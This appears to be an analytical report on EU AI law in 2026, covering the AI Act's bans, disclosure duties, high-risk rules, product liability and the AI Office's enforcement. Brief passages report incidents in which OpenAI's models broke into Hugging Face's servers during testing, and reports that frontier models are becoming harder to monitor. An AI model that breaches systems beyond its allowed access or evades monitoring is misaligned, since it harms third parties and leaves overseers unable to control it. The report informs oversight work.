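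It is less clear how good the safeguards have to be. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, but under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider whose filter very rarely fails would rely on the recitals. But providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so a provider would struggle to defend leaving a well-known workaround open for weeks.

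When authorities judge which corrections are reasonable for an open-weight model, the recitals allow them to consider how the developer released it. This makes sense because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. That limit is also a reason to expect more of the developer before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data, since users can delete a filter that runs outside the model.

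A deployer breaks the bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is not a deployer, but they may still be committing a crime under national law. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or edits that only brighten or sharpen an existing picture. If national law gives testers a defence, the final text published by the Council of the EU lets them check whether a system can produce child abuse material.

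### Disclosure and marking

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act began on 2 August 2026. The provider of a customer-service chatbot must design it to tell people, by the start of the conversation, that they are dealing with a machine. The only general exception is where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. If the chatbot is called Sophie and writes like a human employee, a small robot icon is probably not enough, but a plain opening sentence saying that it is a machine would be.

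The provider of an image generator must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. It might hide a watermark in the pixels or attach signed metadata, which is information stored with the picture. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Metadata alone is weak because it disappears when someone takes a screenshot. The marking duty also covers text, so it seems to apply to the chatbot's answers, though a short reply leaves little room for a watermark. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as spelling correction, are exempt.

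Deployers have separate duties. If an advertising agency publishes a deepfake, such as a realistic picture of a politician at an event that never took place, it must disclose that the picture is artificial. The generator's invisible mark does not replace this disclosure. If the work is obviously satirical or artistic, the agency can make the disclosure in a way that does not spoil it. A company that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label the text as AI-written, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

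For generators already on the market before 2 August 2026, the Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. The extension did not apply to the other duties, so older chatbots had to identify themselves as AI from August. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, but doing so does not create a legal presumption that they comply. If the Commission finds such a code inadequate, it may set binding common rules instead.

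### Which applications are high-risk?

An application can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count, so a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that orders uniforms for new employees is not.

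The second group is AI that is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition covers software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger, but not software that sends the nearest lift to save waiting time. It also covers any software whose failure would endanger someone's health or safety, whatever the software's purpose.

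The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It can qualify if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human already finished, checks past human decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares for an assessment. But a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, is always high-risk.

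Suppose the company in Lyon that makes the recruitment tool also sells a program that converts CVs into a common layout. That program would probably be exempt. If it also gave each applicant a suitability score, it would be profiling them and would lose the exemption. A program that only extracts each applicant's years of experience is harder to classify, because a recruiter could easily use that number to reject people.

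The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before the product goes on the market, show them to the authorities on request and register the product in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register.

### What a high-risk system must do

The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
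- use relevant, sufficiently representative data and check them for bias
- write technical documentation that shows how the system meets the rules
- build in automatic logs, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened
- give deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits
- design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

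These requirements are general. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate for a recruitment tool, for example, or a minimum number of women in its training data. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into tests that a company can run.

For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system, signs a declaration that it complies and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. The company in Lyon would approve its own recruitment tool, and an authority might never look at it unless someone complained. For AI in a medical device, the outside assessment that the device already needs also covers the AI requirements.

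The Omnibus made some duties lighter. The Act already let small companies document their systems on a simplified form, and slightly larger companies can now use it too. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, which applies to all AI systems, is now only a duty to take measures that support their understanding.

The Omnibus may also help companies detect discrimination. A company often cannot tell whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to that minority, but data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. They may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary and where artificial or anonymised data would not work, and they must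 delete it afterwards.

### Why the high-risk rules start later

The table compares the dates on which the main rules for applications start to apply.

| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Chatbots must identify themselves | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
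| Marking output, generators launched from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking output, older generators | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for delaying the high-risk rules is that standards and guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The legislators concluded that keeping the original dates would have made compliance much more expensive. This is a serious argument, particularly for small companies, because without standards a company might pay for the wrong tests and documents.

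Employers and banks already use AI to assess people, and the delay makes those people wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. They can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but these laws do not require the maker of a tool to test and document it in the same way. The delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that did not.

The official reason for the delay is also much weaker for some duties than for others. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is helping to assess them, yet the Omnibus postponed that duty along with the technical requirements. The legislators could have kept the original date for the simplest duties.

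*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, has accused the Commission of scrapping digital rules to please US President Donald Trump. The standards really were late, so the official reason for the new dates holds whatever Trump wanted. But those dates are fixed, so the standards could be late again. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, only three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

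The delay will also have effects after December 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product type, so a company that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early, but AI products rarely stay the same for long, and replacing the model inside a recruitment tool might well count as a significant change.

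### Compensation for defective software

Compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not depend on fault. The directive replaces one from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

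The consolidated text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies the new rules to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original version had "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but an older application can come under the new rules if an update, or the system's own continued learning, changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

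People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Companies cannot claim, and people cannot claim for property used only for work. Makers cannot limit their liability to victims by contract, and member states cannot cap it. Victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

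Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who also builds software, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small companies that make their own software. That is plausible, because most applications face few or no duties under the AI Act, whereas the directive covers nearly all commercial software. But a company with a harmless product may never face a claim.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, weak cybersecurity and whether the product can keep learning. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes will not by itself protect the maker. A product does not become defective merely because a better version comes out.

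### When the defect is in the model

Suppose a company in Ghent sells an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. The app sends each picture to a Californian developer's general-purpose model through an API. The developer updates the model, and it gets worse at recognising death caps. A user photographs one, the app labels it edible, and the user eats it and suffers liver damage.

The app maker is liable as the manufacturer of the product, even if it tested the app carefully and the defect is entirely in the model. A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it builds into the product or allows others to supply.

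**The model developer** is probably liable too. The directive does not mention AI models, but its definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that an app reaches through an API fits this description well. If both companies are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either.

Both companies might argue that the app merely gave false information. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book about mushrooms would not be liable under the directive for a mistake in it. The user would reply that the defect is in the software, which is meant to identify mushrooms, and that the wrong answer is only the way the defect caused harm. The user seems to have the better argument, but the courts will have to decide how to distinguish software from information. That distinction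 is harder to draw for a general chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The representative that a model developer appoints under the AI Act seems to meet this definition. The definition doesn't require the mandate to concern the defect, so a small firm that agreed to keep an American developer's documents could have to pay for the user's liver damage.

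**Evidence** is often the hardest part of such a case, since the user knows little about the model. The user must first show that the claim is plausible, for instance with the photograph, the app's answer and medical records. The court must then order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as data on how well the model recognised poisonous species before and after the update. It can require them to present this evidence in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. If a defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

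The directive regulates disclosure only between the parties to a case. The Ghent company cannot hand over test results it has never seen, so the user has good reason to sue the developer as well.

The user must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. The court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If proof remains excessively difficult, for example because it would require explaining how the AI works internally, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the user shows that it is likely. The defendants can try to rebut each presumption.

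The court also presumes a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to keep logs, should often count as such rules. A mushroom app isn't high-risk, but someone injured by AI in a lift might be able to use this presumption. The Omnibus delayed the requirements for AI in lifts until August 2028, so victims can't rely on them before then.

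**The defences** are of limited help to the two companies. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this defence does not cover software updates within its control or missing updates needed for safety. The developer made the update and the Ghent company agreed to receive updates, so neither can rely on the defence.

The developer has a better defence if the app's design caused the error, for example, if the Ghent company shrank the photographs until important details were lost, or instructed the model to name a single species and never express doubt.

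A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Developers may use this defence often, since they cannot predict everything that a large model will do. It would probably fail here, because a test with pictures of death caps would have revealed the problem. According to the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The court could still reduce the compensation if the user was careless, for example by ignoring a clear warning not to eat anything based on the app alone.

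If the Ghent company pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer. The directive expressly allows small software makers' business customers to waive such claims by contract. It has no such provision for large developers, so the effect of their standard terms depends on national law.

### Modified and open-source models

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then markets it, becomes liable as its manufacturer. The AI Act's one-third test for retrained models does not apply here. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee and creates or increases a danger. A company that sold a model after removing its safeguards could meet this test with very little retraining. It would not be liable for a defect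 in a part its changes did not affect.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the Ghent company had used a model made by volunteers, it would have to pay alone. A developer that gives its model away as part of its business cannot count on this exemption, especially if in return it collects users' personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility.

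### Many countries are late

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

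Some countries have acted since then. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, as Januschewsky notes.

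In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay. Someone poisoned in Spain could therefore have a harder case than someone poisoned in Hungary.

Some differences will remain after every country has implemented the directive. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, whereas Germany generally does. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to rely on the presumptions in complex cases. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this, because the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or weaker than its own.

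### Harm that the directive does not cover

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, which are some of the most likely harms from AI applications. An applicant rejected by the recruitment tool because of their ethnicity has no claim under the directive and would have to rely on discrimination law or the GDPR. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses their money. It gives the example of JPMorgan, whose customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

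In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of these people bring claims under national law that depend on a company's fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that the company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

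The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who led the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a complete set of rules. Her reply does not address compensation, which the Act does not provide. A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the new product liability rules to AI.

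The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have widened the debate to include harm that occurs before release. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers AI development and testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

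The product liability directive would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's models broke into its servers, because only individuals can claim under it. If a model destroyed a person's private files during a test, that person's claim might also fail, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

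## Who enforces the AI Act, and what has enforcement done?

The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most AI applications. The Commission has had formal powers over model developers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. As far as is publicly known, it had not opened formal proceedings against any of them, found any in breach of the rules, or fined any.

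### Who supervises what

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties of model providers and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. A national authority that suspects a problem with a model can ask the Commission to act but cannot fine the developer for breaching those duties. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this split between the Commission and national authorities a hybrid model.

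The AI Omnibus, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some applications too. The office now supervises applications, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

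National authorities still supervise a developer's own applications in a few areas, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, regulated products such as medical devices, and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider.

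| Product or activity | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own model | AI Office |
| The Lyon company's recruitment tool, built on another company's model | National authority |
| The same tool as part of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A model developer's own safety software for a power grid | National authority |
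| A hospital's use of ChatGPT | National authority |
| An EU institution's use of AI | European Data Protection Supervisor |

One problem can still involve two authorities. If the French authority cannot finish investigating the recruitment tool because it knows too little about the Californian model inside, the AI Office has to give it the information. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that ChatGPT breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers.

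### From dialogue to fines

The European Commission normally starts supervising model developers through technical compliance dialogues, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer to companies' questions. It has held these dialogues since the developers' duties began in August 2025, and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

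The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. The European Commission can demand far more access than any customer gets, up to everything the developer's own employees can use, including the model's parameters, its source code and the servers it runs on. It can set a minimum connection speed so that a slow connection does not disrupt the tests. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass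 them.

The Commission may hire independent experts for this work. It must consider, among other things, whether they had contracts with the developer or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best candidates, because few people know how to test frontier models and many of those who do have probably worked with the companies that make them.

The next step is a request for measures under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act. The Commission can ask a developer to:

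- comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and EU representatives
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request particular safeguards, but it can ask for missing paperwork without an evaluation. Before making either request, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

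Under *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is the higher one for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is three-quarters of a year's turnover, though the fine has to be proportionate. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

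The same maximum fine applies whether a developer breaks its duties, gives a misleading answer to a request, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for violations involving information and access, but Article 101 does not. The figure seems to come from the Act's separate rules on fines for AI systems.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and send it preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

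### Can the Commission take a model off the market?

Public accounts disagree about how far the AI Act's new enforcement powers go. When the powers took effect, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that Brussels could cut off companies' access to the EU market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says only that the AI Office may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

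A developer is not free to ignore a "request" under Article 93 to withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, and a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* lists such requests among the ways to enforce the Act. But the developer has to carry out the withdrawal itself, and if it refuses and pays the fine, Article 93 gives the Commission no means of blocking the model. The Commission could try to fine the developer again for continuing to refuse. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but the paragraph that gives the Commission its power to penalise companies covers only fines.

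In urgent cases the Commission has a stronger power, at least in law. Its implementing regulation of July 2026 allows it to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs evidence that suggests an infringement at first sight, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. For example, if a developer released a model without assessing its hacking abilities and criminals started using it to attack hospitals, the Commission could order the developer to stop supplying the model during the investigation.

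A developer could challenge such an order. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a ban arguably goes well beyond that. Interim measures also usually protect the effect of a later decision, but the later decision here would be a fine. The Commission could reply that the Act already treats withdrawal as a legitimate measure, so the order only imposes it earlier. Even if the order is valid, Article 101 does not list disobeying it as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the developer for the underlying infringement instead.

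The AI Office has clearer powers over the applications it supervises. It can withdraw or recall a chatbot such as ChatGPT, inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. After 219 days, the total could exceed the maximum fine for a model, which is 3% of annual turnover. But the AI Office can use these powers only if the application breaks the rules for applications, for example if users aren't told that it is a machine. Withdrawing the chatbot would not stop the developer from selling access to the model through an API.

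The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model from the market, and can probably order this temporarily in an emergency, but it relies on the developer to comply. A company with many European customers would probably comply. A developer that gives away an open-weight model and has no staff or revenue in the EU has much less to lose by refusing.

### The first requests for information

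The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to send them, according to Mätzler. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation, so receiving one does not mean a company is under suspicion.

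The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company does not have to answer a simple request about an AI *system*, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 101 makes no such exception for models, so a developer that ignored the letter would have taken a risk.

The requests covered two subjects. In some, the Commission asked selected developers of the most advanced models about safety. Constantin reported that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen later listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission did not send these questions to every such developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

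Separate requests concerned copyright and the public summary of training data. Nemko Digital says these went to more than 30 companies, while Borak and The Star give the same number for all the requests together. This is most likely because nearly all the recipients had to answer questions about copyright, and a smaller group also had to answer questions about safety. Mätzler likewise says that recipients with systemic-risk models received additional questions.

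Outsiders can partly check how developers meet the copyright duties because the training-data summaries are public, but they have no comparable way to check what developers tell the AI Office about their security.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

After the testing incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX had reported the Commission's demand on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor them, and AI that improves itself.

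By November the Commission had asked for more information about the incidents and, as Uuk notes, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If a developer cannot tell what its model is doing, it will struggle to show that its safeguards work.

Stanciuc reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". That suggests it had not yet demanded access to either company's models.

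The Commission can already request information, evaluate models and ask for measures without opening the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect. Under the implementing regulation, the purpose of such proceedings is to prepare a possible fine, and the Commission can close them without imposing one.

### Staff, experts and complaints

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ because they count different groups:

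- The whole Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament before the new powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds.
- The unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 people in late July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
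- The Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, McNeil reported three days later.

It is unclear how far these groups overlap, so adding the numbers could be misleading. The Omnibus requires the Office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. It also lets the Office recover its costs from companies whose applications break the rules.

The AI Office also gets advice on risks, classification and testing methods from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A simple majority of the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to enforcement. The panel can also ask a developer for information if a third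 of its members agree, according to the institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels for reporting problems. Anyone can complain about an application that the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT. People who work with providers of models or applications can use a confidential whistleblower tool. Companies that build on someone else's model can report its developer through a separate channel.

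None of these channels is meant for an ordinary person with a complaint about a model. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the person could complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but it acknowledges that it is unsure whether the Act allows this. Whistleblowers may be the most useful source of information, because employees are often the only people outside management who know that a test went badly.

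### Is the AI Office too small or too cautious?

Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations sent EU leaders an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report, such as training compute and test results.

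The complaint that the Office has too few staff is persuasive. The unit that evaluates frontier models had roughly one employee for each company that received a request in August, and some of those companies have several models and release new versions every few months. Since July the Office has also had to supervise the developers' own chatbots and AI on the largest platforms. Adding posts would not solve everything, because the Office competes with the developers for the same specialists, and the developers can usually pay more.

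The evidence that the Office has been too cautious is weaker. It sent its first requests within three weeks of gaining the power, and it made formal demands when the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily were inadequate. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Four months without a fine under the AI Act is therefore not unusual.

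The Commission also has good reasons to start with dialogue. A developer can change its testing procedures in weeks, while a court case over a fine could take years. The Commission does not yet know whether the courts will accept its view of how the Act applies to unreleased models, and losing its first major case could weaken its position with every other developer. Talks also help a small office learn how the companies work.

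But dialogue works only if the AI Office can tell whether developers' answers are true. Christoph warns that developers would learn from vague assurances that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. The talks are also confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether they have made a model safer. The Omnibus requires the Office to publish its decisions on applications, but Article 101 does not require it to publish its decisions to fine model developers.

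An evaluation of a frontier model would be a better next step than a quick fine. It would give the Commission its own evidence, show whether its staff can do the work, and make any later penalty easier to defend. If the Commission still relies mainly on developers' accounts a year from now, it will find it much harder to answer critics who say it is too cautious.

### Models released before August 2025

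The Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for every model on the market. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Until then, the Commission cannot fine a developer for lacking, for example, a training-data summary for such a model. A developer that withdraws the model before the deadline may never have to write the summary.

The delay does not cover applications built on old models, such as a chatbot that uses a model from 2024. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to work out which of their models the delay covers and to document their reasons.

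That can be difficult for newer versions, which share an older model's deadline if they come from the same pre-training run. There is no public evidence that the models in last summer's incidents share an older model's deadline, but the Commission would need to establish which pre-training runs they came from before fining either company for breaking the model rules.

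## Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers some chatbots because of their features or the platforms they are part of. ChatGPT comes under the law's strictest rules because it can search the web, and Grok does because it is built into the social network X. It is less clear whether those rules also cover an ordinary conversation in which the chatbot doesn't search the web or publish anything.

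### A law about other people's content

The DSA regulates intermediary services, which transmit, store or help people find information that others provide. For example, a social network stores its users' posts, and a search engine links to other people's websites. The EU adopted the law in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Marco Bassini of Tilburg University explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law assumes an intermediary stays essentially neutral towards the content it handles and so has no editorial responsibility for it. That assumption is hard to apply to a company whose chatbot composes its own answers.

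The definition of an online search engine leaves more room for chatbots. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives it in full. It requires an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information. A list of links is one such format, and a written summary could be another.

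Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) argues for this functional reading. It says that a chatbot that reads and summarises websites does the same job as a search engine, and that the Commission had already looked at substance rather than form when it decided who counted as the provider of X. Recital 119 of the AI Act is stronger support. Its example of AI used to provide a search engine is a chatbot that searches the web, adds the results to its existing knowledge and combines them into a single answer.

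The argument that a chatbot is a search engine is weakest on the requirement that a search engine be an intermediary service. Verfassungsblog suggests that ChatGPT meets this requirement because it stores users' feedback, as a host does. This isn't convincing, because storing what a user typed does not turn the chatbot's answer into the user's content. No court has ruled on the question. Opponents can also point to the cost of the strictest rules, which estimates put at between $150 million and €260 million a year for one large platform, but that is a policy objection and doesn't affect what the definition means.

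The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform instead, the category for social networks and marketplaces. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) treats it as a mixture of a search engine and a platform, partly because users can make their own versions of ChatGPT, known as custom GPTs. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the platform label would have shielded OpenAI from liability, since the law protects hosts from liability for what their users upload. This overstates the label's effect. The protection depends on who supplied the content, so OpenAI would still have had to show that ChatGPT's answers came from its users, an odd argument that the label would have made only a little easier.

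### What the Commission decided

The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 22 October 2025 OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The figure rose to 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. Companies count their own users and the Commission does not vouch for their methods, but the true number for that period would be below the threshold only if OpenAI had overcounted more than threefold.

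The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. The Commission has so far published two sentences of reasoning. It says ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

**Does the designation cover the whole chatbot?** The answer should be in the decision, but the European Commission still listed its text as "not yet available" on 6 November. The same list gives the designated service as "ChatGPT", with no restriction to search, but this doesn't establish that the whole chatbot is covered. The list also names Snapchat without restriction, although, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its private messages.

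OpenAI's wording is narrower. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". Politico, as summarised by The Next Web, also read the designation as leaving most conversations uncovered. On that view, the strictest rules apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when the same person then discusses with it whom to vote for.

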